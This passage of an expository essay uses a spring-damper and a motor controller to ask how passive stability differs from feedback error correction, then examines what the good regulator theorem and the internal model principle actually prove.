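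Cutting the power also distinguishes the two machines. If a tap then sets each mass moving at 1 metre per second, the spring stops its mass after 18 centimetres and pulls it back, while the mass on the unpowered motor keeps moving. But this shows only that the motor needs power, not that it was correcting an error. The open-loop heater in the first section also stopped warming the room when its power was cut, although it measured nothing.

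Cutting the signal while leaving the power on is more informative, but the outcome depends on what the circuit does without a reading. If it treats a missing signal as zero, the motor stops pushing and the mass drifts. If it holds the last reading, and that was 0.1 metres at zero velocity, the motor pushes with a constant 0.4 newtons, and the mass moves 5 metres in five seconds. Willems (1997) notes in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback* that ordinary controllers can output a default value when a sensor signal fails and resume their work later. A spring has no signal that could fail separately from its force.

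If the signal is delayed, the controller still receives every measurement, but the motor responds to where the mass was a moment earlier. With a delay of more than about 0.32 seconds, the swings grow instead of dying away. Electrical noise on the sensor line has a milder effect, making the motor jitter. The velocity term is especially vulnerable if the circuit calculates velocity from successive positions, because estimating a rate of change amplifies noise, as Stone notes in the course slides *Basic Concepts in Control*. Neither intervention has an equivalent in the spring machine.

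Finally, the experimenter can change the motor's set point, whereas the spring machine has no such setting. If the motor's force becomes 4(0.5 − x) − 4v, its mass moves to 0.5 metres and resists disturbance there exactly as it did at 0.

### Is the spring's anchor a set point?

The spring does have an anchor, though. If somebody unbolts the spring and damper from the wall and fixes them half a metre further along, the mass also settles at 0.5 metres and resists disturbance as before. Moving the anchor back by 0.3 metres has the same effect as the biased sensor. By Flint's measure of retargetability, the anchor seems to do nearly as well as the dial, because it is one small part whose position sets the target. A critic could therefore say that the tests work only because the experimenter already knows which machine has a sensor and which has an anchor.

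Willems illustrates the difficulty with the automatic door closer, which has a spring that shuts the door and a damper that stops it from slamming. Willems finds it natural to call the door the plant and the closer the controller, since a designer chooses the stiffness and damping to make the door close quickly and gently. Yet the closer contains no sensor and sends no signal. Physically, the door and the closer are two mechanical parts exerting forces on each other, and neither has a special role. Willems concludes that the distinction between plant and controller becomes clear only when we know how the purposeful system came about.

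We can look for a difference between the two machines without knowing who built them. Willems also observes that logic devices work in one direction, unlike ordinary physical components. The input voltage of an operational amplifier determines its output, but forcing the output to some value does not produce the matching input. This suggests pushing on the mass of each machine and checking whether the force reaches the part that sets the target. It reaches the spring's anchor, because the spring and damper pull on the anchor as hard as they pull on the mass. In the other machine, the reaction force acts on the motor's mounting and not on the dial.

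The energy needed to change the target also differs. If the mass is clamped at 0, moving the anchor to 0.5 metres stretches the spring and takes half a joule. Turning the dial takes almost no energy, however strong the motor is. The Watt governor is intermediate, since its arms take a little power from the engine to move the valve. Whether something counts as a signal in this sense is therefore a matter of degree, though the difference between the motor and the spring is large.

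A machine can have a working dial without correcting errors. Suppose that in a third machine, a second motor moves the spring's anchor to whatever position the dial indicates, counting its own turns and never measuring the mass. The spring no longer pushes back on the dial, which takes almost no energy to turn, and the mass moves to the new target. But the spring alone returns the mass there after a disturbance, and nothing measures an error. (Some theories of movement treat muscles as springs of this kind.) Changing the set point therefore shows only that a signal controls the target. To show that the system corrects errors, the experimenter must find a part that tracks the mass, alter its reading without moving the mass, and see whether the force changes. Finding that part requires access to the inside of the machine.

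### A steady load and integral control

The original two machines respond to a constant load in the same way. If a weight on a cord and pulley pulls each mass with 2 newtons, both masses settle 0.5 metres off centre, where a restoring force of 4 × 0.5 newtons balances the load. The motor fails to bring its mass back to the target, just as the proportional heater left the room at 18 degrees.

Integral control removes the offset here too. Let z be the position error accumulated since the start, so that dz/dt = x, and let the motor also push against z with a gain of 1:

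dv/dt = −4x − 4v − z + F

The mass can settle only at x = 0, because z keeps changing anywhere else. It does settle, because the system's three natural patterns of motion shrink at rates of 0.38, 1 and 2.62 per second. When the 2-newton load is applied, the mass moves out by about 0.41 metres in the first two seconds and then slowly returns. It is 3 centimetres off after ten seconds and eventually settles at exactly 0, with z equal to 2. The accumulated error then produces a force that balances the load. This is an instance of a more general rule that a controller must contain a matching model of a disturbance to reject it exactly.

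The two original machines stay half a metre off for as long as the load lasts. So a steady push on the mass can distinguish this controller from the spring and damper, if the experimenter waits long enough. This leaves open whether a more elaborate arrangement of springs and dampers could do what this controller does.

### Energy that no spring could supply

Whether a spring and a feedback controller can behave in the same way depends on the limit on how much energy a passive device can give out. *Bounded Disturbance Amplification for Mass Chains with Passive Interconnection* (2022) gives this limit for a mechanical device that starts with no stored energy. When an outside force moves the device's terminal, the integral of force times velocity up to any moment must not be negative.

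An experimenter can check this for a linear device by moving it back and forth at a steady frequency ω, in radians per second, and recording the ratio of force to velocity, which is a complex number. The real part comes from the force that opposes the velocity, and it determines how much energy the device absorbs over a full cycle. The imaginary part comes from the springlike force, which takes in energy and gives it back within the cycle. Hogan and Buerger list the full requirements for passivity, one of which is that the real part must not be negative at any frequency.

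With position and velocity feedback alone, the ratio is 4 − 4i/ω. The real part is always 4, so this controller passes, as it should, since a spring and damper have the same ratio. With integral control, the ratio becomes

4 − 4i/ω − 1/ω²

and its real part is 4 − 1/ω². This is negative when ω is less than 0.5, which means swings that take longer than about 12.6 seconds.

The motor can add energy to a slow swing because the accumulated error, z, lags behind position. During a steady swing, the oscillating part of z equals −v/ω², where v is the velocity and ω is the angular frequency. The motor pushes against z, so this part of its force acts in the direction of the velocity, opposite to a damper's force. In a fast swing, little error builds up before the mass crosses the centre, and the ordinary damping is stronger than this push. In a slow swing, more error builds up and the push is stronger.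 At 0.25 radians per second, the real part of the impedance is −12, so if the experimenter moves the mass with a peak speed of 0.1 metres per second, the motor gives out 0.06 watts on average, or about 1.5 joules per swing.

No combination of springs, dampers and masses can behave like the integral controller. Hogan and Buerger note that any assembly of passive elements is itself passive, provided that the connections between them add no energy. *Bounded Disturbance Amplification* reports the converse for linear devices: any ratio meeting the conditions for passivity can be achieved with springs, dampers and inerters. An inerter produces a force proportional to the relative acceleration of its two ends. The linear devices that can be built from these parts are therefore exactly the passive ones, and the integral controller is not passive.

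The same conditions rule out any linear arrangement of springs and dampers that removes the offset. An arrangement that holds the mass at exactly 0 against every steady load, while still letting it move, needs a force-to-velocity ratio that grows faster than 1/ω as the shaking frequency ω falls. The conditions allow the ratio to grow as fast as 1/ω, as it does for an ordinary spring, but no faster. Any such arrangement therefore has a finite stiffness under a steady load and gives way by some distance. The only exception is a rigid connection, which doesn't let the mass move at all.

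Attaching more mass shows the same property more dramatically. Hogan and Buerger show that a large enough mass will destabilise any motion controller with integral action, even one that is stable on its own. For the machine here, the limit is a total of 16 kg, at which the mass swings at exactly 0.5 radians per second and the motor neither supplies nor absorbs net energy. Above that, the swings are slower and the motor adds energy to them. With 20 kg on the track, even a slight tap starts an oscillation that grows until something breaks or the motor reaches its limit. The spring and damper would eventually bring 20 kg to rest, and so would the motor without integral control.

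None of this contradicts Hogan's postulate, because a physical system may contain a source of power, and Hogan's own diagrams of equivalent systems include ideal sources of force and motion. The shaking test detects a power source, which need not measure anything. A violin bow, for example, feeds energy into a string without comparing the string's position with a target. The motor without integral control does measure an error, yet it passes the passivity test. Failing the test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for error correction. Failure is better evidence of error correction when the same machine also removes the offset from steady loads of different sizes, since no linear passive device can do that.

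### Static friction

So far the track has been frictionless. Static friction, the force that must be overcome before an object starts to slide, can mimic either result. Suppose friction resists motion with up to 1 newton. A steady load of 0.8 newtons will not move the mass in either of the first two machines, so neither shows an offset, even though one contains nothing that corrects errors. With the 2-newton load, a mass starting from 0 stops about 0.25 metres off instead of 0.5, because friction holds part of the load.

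Friction can also make a good controller hard to detect. Stone describes how an integral controller keeps accumulating error while the mass is stuck near the set point, until the force jerks the mass loose, it overshoots, and the process repeats. For this reason, *Interaction Stability*, Hogan's lecture slides, assumes there is no static friction before proving that such coupled systems are stable. An experimenter who cannot remove static friction should use several loads, all well above the force at which the mass first slips.

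The table gives predictions for the frictionless machines. The mass starts at rest at 0 unless otherwise noted, and a "tap" sets it moving at 1 metre per second.

| Intervention | Spring and damper | Motor with position and velocity feedback | The same motor with integral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap | Moves out 0.18 m and returns to 0 | Follows the same path as the spring | Crosses 0 once, then returns to it |
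| Steady 2 N load | Settles 0.5 m off | Settles 0.5 m off | Returns to 0 |
| Position sensor reads 0.3 m too high | Stays at 0 | Settles at −0.3 m | Settles at −0.3 m |
| Power off, then tap | Moves out 0.18 m and returns to 0 | Glides away | Glides away |
| Sensor readings freeze at 0.1 m and zero velocity | Stays at 0 | Accelerates away steadily | Accelerates away faster and faster |
| Signal delayed by 0.4 s, then tap | No signal to delay; returns to 0 | Swings grow | Swings grow |
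| Target moved to 0.5 m | Settles at 0.5 m if somebody moves the anchor | Settles at 0.5 m when somebody turns the dial | Settles at 0.5 m when somebody turns the dial |
| Push on the mass while holding the anchor or dial | Anchor feels the push | Dial feels nothing | Dial feels nothing |
| Slow shaking at 0.25 radians per second | Absorbs energy | Absorbs energy | Gives out energy |
| 19 kg added, then tap | Swings die away | Swings die away | Swings grow |

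## What does the good regulator theorem prove?

A motor can imitate a spring exactly, so telling them apart means looking inside. If controllers had to contain models and bowls didn't, we could distinguish control from passive stability by looking for models. The theorem that the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) proved doesn't establish that difference, because it covers the bowl too and is much weaker than the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

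### Disturbance, response and outcome

The theorem involves three variables. S is what happens in the system outside the regulator, R is what the regulator does in response, and Z is the outcome, which depends on both. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z includes whether the shot hits. Conant and Ashby begin with a separate variable for disturbances, but their proof doesn't use it, so S can stand for the disturbance.

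They measure success by the entropy of Z, which describes how spread out the probabilities of the outcomes are. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. In bits, it is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A regulator is optimal if no other way of responding to S would give the outcome a lower entropy. This criterion measures how consistent the outcome is, regardless of whether it is desirable. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, borrows the example of a thermostat that counts as an excellent regulator by this measure because it reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit (177 degrees Celsius).

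### The proof

A small table from Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) shows how the proof works. Each row is a disturbance, each column is an action, and the letters are outcomes.

| Disturbance | Action α | Action β | Action γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose the three disturbances are equally likely. A regulator that always takes action α produces each outcome a third of the time, so the entropy of the outcomes is 1.58 bits. A better regulator responds to disturbance 1 with β and to 2 with α, but chooses between γ and α with equal probability when the disturbance is 3. The outcome is then a with probability 5/6 and c with probability 1/6, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always responded to 3 with γ, the outcome would always be a and the entropy would be zero.

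The general proof relies on the same improvement:

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes answers the same disturbance with two actions that lead to different outcomes.
2. One of these outcomes must be at least as likely overall as the other. Change the regulator so that it takes the action leading to that outcome whenever it would have taken either.
3. The likelier outcome gains exactly as much probability as the other loses. Making two probabilities more unequal in this way always lowers the entropy.
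4. The original regulator was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. So an optimal regulator always gets the same outcome from the same disturbance.
5. It might still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity, and the simplest optimal regulator does without it.

The simplest optimal regulator therefore answers each disturbance with one definite action. This means that R is a function of S, which is all the theorem proves. In the table, the function sends 1 to β, 2 to α and 3 to γ. Another function sends 1 to γ, 2 to β and 3 to α, which makes the outcome c every time and is equally good by the entropy measure.

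### How little "model" means

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's events "as seen through a mapping h". People usually expect more from a model, such as parts that correspond to parts of the original. The regulator in the table needs only a list with three entries. The list reflects the game, since anyone who knew that the regulator was aiming for a could use it to find the a's in the table. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a regulator will reflect even this much of its system. Another of Ashby's tables has five disturbances, and a single action produces outcome a against four of them. If the fifth never occurs, the regulator can take that action every time and ignore the disturbance. Its action is still a function of S, though a constant one, and Harwood thinks it makes no sense to call such a regulator a model.

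The word "every" in the title is wrong too. Conant and Ashby concede that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is needlessly complex. They also admit that with so many definitions of a model, "one could make practically any assertion one likes". Yet they conclude that the brain must model its environment. That follows only if the brain is an optimal regulator and "model" means no more than a function.

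Writers still cite the theorem for what its title claims. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that computation is enough for consciousness, accepts that regulation requires internal models and gives the thermostat's model of room temperature as an example. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), however, considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

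### Does the bowl model the marble?

Let S be the position where somebody releases a marble in a bowl, R the bowl's push there, and Z the position where the marble comes to rest. Every release within the basin ends at the bottom, so the entropy of Z is zero, and R is a function of S. By Conant and Ashby's definitions, the bowl is an optimal regulator and a model of the marble.

The theorem doesn't require a regulator to choose its action, so it doesn't matter that the bowl doesn't choose how hard to push. The theorem compares the regulator with other possible regulators, whether or not this one could have acted differently. It therefore can't distinguish the spring and damper from the motor in the previous section, since both apply the force −4x − 4v. Ashby wasn't trying to exclude passive devices either. His textbook contrasts a tortoise, whose shell blocks blows, with a fencer, who watches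 the opponent and parries, and describes the two defences as fundamentally the same. Both keep disturbances from reaching the quantities that matter for survival, such as blood volume.

A regulator can also score well on the entropy measure because of a passive attractor. A commenter on a 2021 post by John Wentworth imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. If a regulator could keep them clean only some of the time, it might get the lowest entropy by doing nothing, because the streets would then always be filthy. Another commenter replies that "good" here only means keeping the outcome regular. This is a fair reading of the definition, but it doesn't help distinguish a controller from an attractor.

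In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) deals with the garbage problem by comparing outcomes with the regulator on and off. Ruffini measures how irregular a record of outcomes is by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. "Model" now means information that the regulator and the world share, so that knowing one makes the other shorter to describe. If switching the regulator on shortens the program by some number of bits, explanations in which the regulator and the world share less information than that become improbable, and the upper limit on each one's probability halves with every bit it falls short.

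The regulator in the garbage city doesn't count as good, because the streets would be just as full without it. But comparing outcomes with and without a regulator shows only that it makes a difference, and Ruffini notes that the result is the same whether the regulator is open-loop or closed-loop. If the bowl were flat, marbles flicked at random would scatter, and the record of where they came to rest would be longer. The shape of the bowl would therefore count as a good regulator too.

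### Sensing the cause or sensing the error

Ashby's textbook describes a water bath whose thermostat responds to a cold flask only after the flask is in the bath and the water has begun to cool. This is *error-controlled* regulation. A *cause-controlled* regulator senses the disturbance itself and can act before any error occurs. Conant and Ashby illustrate both with a cow. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when icy air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold.

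The three-by-three table shows why error control cannot be perfect. A regulator that senses only the outcome receives less information about the disturbance the better it works. If it always kept the outcome at a, it would receive the same signal whatever the disturbance, so it would always take the same action. But every column contains three different letters, so no single action can always produce a.

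This argument treats regulation as a single move. Over time, a controller can use stored information about past errors to remove the error completely, as the integral controller in the previous section did. But it can do this only after some error has occurred, which is why Conant and Ashby call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior". They set it aside before proving the theorem, though they later say that the result covers error control too.

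In practice, error control has an advantage that this ranking leaves out. The room in the first section lost heat at a rate of 0.1 (T − A), where T is the temperature inside and A is the temperature outside. A cause-controlled heater that measured only the outside temperature could supply h = 0.1 (20 − A) degrees per hour. This would exactly balance the heat loss at 20 degrees, so a room that started at that temperature would stay there whatever the weather. But if it were 0 degrees outside and an open window doubled the rate of heat loss, the cause-controlled heater would still supply 2 degrees per hour, and the room would cool to 10 degrees. The error-controlled heater with h = 0.9 (20 − T) would let the room cool only from 18 degrees to about 16.4, even though it measures only the inside temperature.

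The theorem best fits regulators like the cause-controlled heater, which never measures the room's temperature. The heater contains something like a model, because the factor of 0.1 in its rule has to match the walls. But it doesn't correct errors, so a regulator can be ideal by Conant and Ashby's standard and still lack the feature that separates the thermostat from the marble.

An ordinary thermostat fits the theorem badly. Harwood's main example is a thermostat that measures changes in the temperature outside. In a comment on Harwood's explanation, Richard Kennaway objects that a room thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which is Z, not S. For the same reason, he says, the theorem doesn't cover any system that senses the variable it controls. Harwood replies that if time is divided into short steps, the present temperature is S and the temperature a moment later is Z. Kennaway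 rejects this because the thermostat operates in continuous time.

Dividing time into steps makes the diagram fit, but S then omits draughts that arrive during a step, and the original proof assumes that S and R completely determine the outcome. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) removes this assumption. In its version, the regulator sees only an observation X, and unseen influences also affect S and Z. The simplest regulator that minimises entropy still answers each observation with one definite action, and it gives the same answer to two observations that imply the same probabilities for S. Harwood stresses that this describes only the regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure.

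Thermostats raise another problem, which time steps don't solve. A common household thermostat turns the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Between the two, the heating may be on or off, depending on which switching temperature the room reached last. The thermostat's action is therefore not a function of the room's current temperature. So by Conant and Ashby's definition, the thermostat is not a model of the room's temperature, even though the bowl is a model of the marble's position. This result is odd, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a thermostat isn't optimal.

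### Storing information for a later task

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, looks for conditions under which a regulator must actually carry a model inside it. In this version, the regulator makes an observation X, which gives it some information about S. It keeps a record M of what it has seen. Later, another observation, Y, reveals which task it has to perform, and it chooses an action using only M and Y. Wentworth lists four conditions:

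- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, judged by the average value of the outcomes.
- It has to keep information from X until Y arrives.
- It keeps as little information as it can while still making the best decisions.
- The possible tasks are varied enough. If two observations imply different probabilities for S, at least one task must call for different actions after them.

Suppose a machine sees the roll of a die, then somebody covers the die and asks about the number. If the question is always whether the number is even, the machine needs only two different records. If it might be asked either that or whether the number is above three, it needs four, since it can treat 1 and 3 alike, and also 4 and 6. If it might be asked whether the roll was any particular number, it needs six. In poor light the machine might be unable to tell a 5 from a 6, and would use one record for both,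 in effect treating them as equally likely.

If two observations imply the same probabilities for S, the same actions are best after both, so storing a difference between them would waste memory. Observations that imply different probabilities require different actions in some task, so their records must differ. M therefore corresponds exactly to the posterior distribution, the probabilities of S given X. "Model" now means stored information about the system, which somebody could look for inside the regulator. A comment on Wentworth's post suggests searching for whatever a system retains from one time to another. Another comment points out that M is not the whole model, because one also has to know how the regulator uses each record. The six records in the example could be arbitrary symbols, and one could match them to numbers only by looking at the machine's answers.

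The bowl does not meet these conditions, because no later information gives it a different task. Neither does the ordinary thermostat. Its dial selects a task, but the thermostat can measure the room again whenever it needs to, so it has no observation to store. A system without a stored model can therefore still correct errors, while the machine with the die stores a model and corrects nothing. Wentworth expects the theorem to apply to most neural networks after careful setup, but real networks would only approximately meet the requirements of perfect decisions and minimal memory. A short online critique, *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, argues that results of this kind are close to trivial.

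### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator, including those that are not optimal and see only part of their surroundings. To get this generality, they give up the idea that a model is a property of the regulator alone. They use "agent" for whichever system the observer chooses to treat as the regulator. At each step, the agent's state determines its action, and its next state depends on its present state and a sensor reading.

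The observer also chooses a *good set*, the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a *regulating set*, a group of combined states that the system never leaves once inside. Virgo and colleagues give a basin of attraction as an example of a set that a system never leaves.

A simplified thermostat illustrates the role of beliefs. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating on if it reads 19 degrees or less, turns it off if it reads 21 or more, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the heating is on at 19 degrees, the room warms to 20 and then 21, the heating goes off, the room cools to 20 and then 19, and the cycle repeats. These states form a regulating set for an observer who counts 19 to 21 degrees as good.

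In this cycle, the heating is on only when the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. The observer can therefore interpret the "on" state as a belief that the temperature is 19 or 20, and the "off" state as a belief that it is 20 or 21. These beliefs also update sensibly. One step of heating takes a room at 19 or 20 degrees to 20 or 21. The thermostat then switches off if the sensor reads 21 and stays on if it reads 20, so the new belief includes the sensor's reading in both cases. The new belief is vaguer than the reading, which the theory allows as a kind of forgetting.

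In the general proof, an agent's belief in a given state is the set of environment states paired with that state in the regulating set. The system never leaves the regulating set, so the environment's next state is always one paired with the agent's next state, which is what it means for the beliefs to update consistently. The converse also holds. If an observer can attribute consistent beliefs to the agent that always imply that things are going well, the agent is a good regulator. Virgo and colleagues prove this for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and say that it is not obvious how to extend the result to random ones.

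They accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its attributed belief is always that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Likewise, if an observer treats the bowl as the agent and the marble as its environment, the bowl always "believes" that the marble is somewhere in a region it won't leave.

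Virgo and colleagues say that the notion of triviality needs more work, and they don't propose a test in which trivial beliefs indicate passive stability and changing ones indicate control. They also emphasise that the observer decides which part of the system is the agent and what counts as success. Apart from a technical difference in how the two parts take turns, their definition treats agent and environment alike, so an observer could equally well say that the room regulates the thermostat.

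The spring and damper show why the proposed test would fail. An observer can treat them as an agent whose state is their length and its rate of change. Each state corresponds to exactly one position and velocity of the mass, so the attributed belief is always precise and changes whenever the mass moves. By this standard, the spring and damper have a better model than the thermostat, each of whose two states is compatible with two temperatures. The observer would attribute the same beliefs to the motor's circuit, which reads position and velocity, although only the motor has a sensor that an experimenter could bias.

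## What does the internal model principle prove about error correction?

The good regulator theorem treats disturbances as separate events with fixed probabilities, so a regulator's "model" can be just a list of responses. But many disturbances follow a pattern over time, such as a steady load or the vibration of an engine. The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976, covers these disturbances. According to the principle, a controller that brings the error to exactly zero, and would still do so if the plant changed slightly, must use feedback from the quantity it regulates, and the feedback path must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

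The internal model principle is a stronger result than Conant and Ashby's. Although it refers to feedback, it doesn't distinguish the thermostat from the marble, because a weight hanging on a spring can satisfy it without measuring anything.

### Cancelling a steady push and a vibration

Let x be the gap between some quantity and its target, and suppose that it changes according to

dx/dt = −x + u + d

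where u is the controller's action, d is the disturbance and time is in seconds. Without a controller, a constant disturbance of d = 1 would leave an error of 1. Proportional control with u = −9x gives dx/dt = −10x + 1, and the error settles at 0.1.

The controller can also respond to the accumulated error z, where dz/dt = x, by using u = −9x − 2z. The error then fades to zero, as it does with the integral controller on the track, and z ends at 0.5, so that −2z cancels the disturbance. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives integral control as the familiar example of an internal model. Once the error is gone, z stays constant, as the disturbance does, and in that sense z copies the process behind the disturbance.

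Now let the disturbance be a vibration, d = sin 2t. Proportional control alone leaves x swinging by 0.098 either way. Adding the accumulated error doesn't help, and even makes the swing slightly larger, at 0.0995. To remove it, the controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency as the disturbance. This one stores two numbers, a and b:

da/dt = x − 2b

db/dt = 2a

u = −9x − 20a

The error drives the oscillator for a few seconds, until x is almost zero. After that the oscillator runs on its own, with a = 0.05 sin 2t. The controller's action is then −20a = −sin 2t, which cancels the disturbance.

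This example shows why the principle holds. When the error is zero, the controller receives no information about the disturbance, yet it must keep producing −sin 2t. It must therefore be able to generate that signal by itself.

The controller needs a separate copy of each disturbance pattern. With only the oscillator, a constant disturbance of 1 still leaves an error of 0.1, so a controller that faces both disturbances needs both z and the oscillator. Each copy also has to be accurate. If the vibration speeds up to sin 2.2t while the oscillator stays at its old frequency, x swings by about 0.02. Engineers therefore use the method mainly where they know the frequencies in advance. *The linear regulator problem for passive systems with strong stability* (Li, Zhou and Weiss, 2026) assumes known frequencies for both the disturbance and the signal that the plant has to follow.

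### Why the plant has to be allowed to change

A cruder controller could also deal with the constant disturbance. If the designer knows that d will be 1, the rule u = −9x − 1 holds the error at zero without accumulating anything. But if the actuator wears and delivers only 90 per cent of the intended action, the error settles at 0.011. With the same worn actuator, the integral controller still brings the error to zero, because z grows to 0.556 instead of 0.5.

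Wonham divides the principle into two assertions. The first is that a system that uses error feedback and regulates perfectly contains an internal model. The second is that a system whose regulation stays perfect when the system changes must contain both error feedback and an internal model. The second is more interesting for anyone who hopes to infer error correction from behaviour, because it concludes that there is feedback rather than assuming it.

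*Internal Models in Regulation, Stabilization, and Tracking* (González and Antsaklis, 1989) explains that in robust regulation, which has to survive such changes, the controller itself must contain the internal model. Otherwise, the controller and plant need only contain it between them, so the plant may supply it.

For example, suppose a valve lets water into a tank in proportion to the shortfall from a target level of 1 metre, so that the level h follows dh/dt = 9(1 − h). The level settles at exactly 1 metre, although the valve stores nothing. The tank itself accumulates the inflow, so it plays the role of z. If the tank then leaks at a rate of 0.1h, the level settles 1.1 centimetres too low. Somebody who looked inside the valve for an internal model would find none, even though regulation was perfect before the leak.

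### The abstract theorem

The linear version relies on differential equations, but Wonham (*Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, 1976) proved a version for abstract automata, which step from one state to the next by a fixed rule. Cai and Wonham later included it in a textbook.

A room might need 1 unit of heat in the morning, 0 in the afternoon, 1 in the evening and 2 at night, with the same weather every day. Its heater has a wheel with four settings, which supply the heat needed in each quarter of the day, in order. After each quarter, the wheel moves on one place if the room was at the right temperature, and otherwise stays where it is. If the wheel starts on "evening" in the morning, the temperature is right by luck, because morning and evening both need 1 unit, and the wheel moves on to "night". The room is then too hot in the afternoon and the evening, so the wheel stays on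 "night". From that night on, the setting matches the time of day.

Let X be the set of all combined states, here the 16 pairings of a time of day with a wheel setting. The function α takes each combined state to the next one, and γ picks out the controller's part, the wheel setting. K is the set of good states, in which the room is at the right temperature. There are six, the four in which wheel and day match and the two lucky ones that confuse morning with evening. Inside K is a smaller set A, the states that the system settles into and never leaves. Here A contains only the four matching states. The theorem needs two more conditions:

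- *Feedback.* Take any two good states x and y with the same controller state. Their next controller states must also be the same. In symbols, if γ(x) = γ(y), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)).
- *Observability.* Different states in A must sooner or later produce different controller states. If x ≠ y, then γ(αⁿ(x)) ≠ γ(αⁿ(y)) for some number of steps n, which may be zero.

The wheel meets the feedback condition because it moves forward one place from any good state, whatever the time of day. It meets the observability condition because the four matching states have different settings from the start.

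The proof is short:

1. By the feedback condition, the controller's next state in K depends only on its present state. There is therefore a rule α_C for the controller alone, with α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)).
2. Suppose two different states in A had the same controller state. By this rule, their controller states would be the same at every later step too, which observability forbids.
3. Each state in A therefore has its own controller state. Anyone who can see the controller can work out the state of the whole system, and following α_C forwards gives its future.

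In this sense, the controller's dynamics are a copy of the environment's. The wheel moves through its four settings in time with the four quarters of the day.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that calling this a model of the environment requires the further assumption that, once regulation is perfect, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. They find this assumption strong and hard to motivate. Without it, they can still show that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself.

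Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* (2025) explains the proof in plain language. A reader commented that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion, since its conditions already link the system's states to sequences of controller states, and those sequences to single controller states. Harwood replied, "That sounds about right", and added that Wonham claims real controllers meet these conditions when they are working properly. The theorem's interest then depends on whether real controllers do meet the conditions.

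### A controller with no error to correct

The condition called "feedback" describes how the controller behaves in the good states, where the error signal is zero. The controller receives no feedback there, so it runs on its own. Wonham quotes the river pilot who trained Mark Twain, who said to steer by the shape of the river in one's head and "never mind the one that's before your eyes".

Once the wheel matches the time of day, it is no different from a timer. If the thermometer then failed and the wheel kept moving on every quarter, the room would stay at the right temperature, and the wheel would still count as a model of the weather. But if somebody turned the wheel by one place, nothing would turn it back. The theorem's conclusion is the same whether or not the heater can still correct errors. Baltieri and colleagues reach a similar result when they interpret the controller's states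 as beliefs. The beliefs change over time, but the controller's observations don't affect them.

Many systems that correct errors fall outside the theorem. Baltieri and colleagues describe a controller that has to keep a quantity within some margin despite noise. It must keep reacting even while the quantity is within the margin, so it never runs on its own and fails the feedback condition. The simplified thermostat from the previous section fails for the same reason, even without noise. Both 20 and 21 degrees count as good, but the thermostat leaves the heating on at 20 and turns it off at 21, so its next state still depends on the room.

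Proportional control falls outside the theorem because it doesn't bring the error to zero. With u = −9x, the error in the linear example stays within 0.1 for any disturbance between −1 and 1, however irregular, provided that it starts there. With u = −99x, the bound is 0.01. Neither controller stores anything or contains a copy of the disturbance. Wonham accepts that error feedback alone can make errors small, though only with a strong response to each error. Real sensors are noisy and real disturbances irregular, so a controller can usually achieve only small errors, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a model in those cases.

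Harwood was looking for a proof that anything that behaves like an agent must be built like one, and lists several reasons the principle doesn't provide it. Some concern the controller's independence from its surroundings. A successful agent may keep adjusting to what it observes, but the feedback condition rules this out while the controller is succeeding. The theorem also doesn't allow for randomness. If the weather didn't repeat, the wheel would soon be wrong, and only a controller that kept responding could keep up.

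The theorem also does not require any causal link between the controller and what it models. Harwood imagines two accurate clocks in different towns. Each counts as a model of the other, but smashing one would not affect the other. The controller need not act on its environment either, since the theorem describes only how their combined state changes.

Harwood also objects that the theorem concerns only the good states, when an agent would seem to need a model of the bad ones too to get from a bad state to a good one. The theorem doesn't describe how the system reaches the good states or rank one bad state above another. Harwood's last objection is that its conditions are too easy to meet. These are fair criticisms of the principle as a theory of agents, though Wonham claimed little for it as one, writing that it "crudely represents only a primitive 'intelligence'". For error correction,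 the omission of bad states is the most serious problem, because only in those states is there an error to correct.

### A weight on a spring with an internal model

Engineers often quiet a vibrating machine by attaching a second, smaller mass to it with a spring. *Multiple Degree of Freedom Systems*, a set of engineering course notes, shows that the machine stops moving altogether if this *vibration absorber*, taken alone, would swing at the same frequency as the force. <br>

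The absorber itself keeps swinging. According to *Multiple Degree of Freedom Systems*, it swings as far as a steady force of the same size would stretch its spring. *Tuned Vibration Absorber*, a page from an online teaching laboratory, gives this distance as the size of the force divided by the stiffness of the spring.

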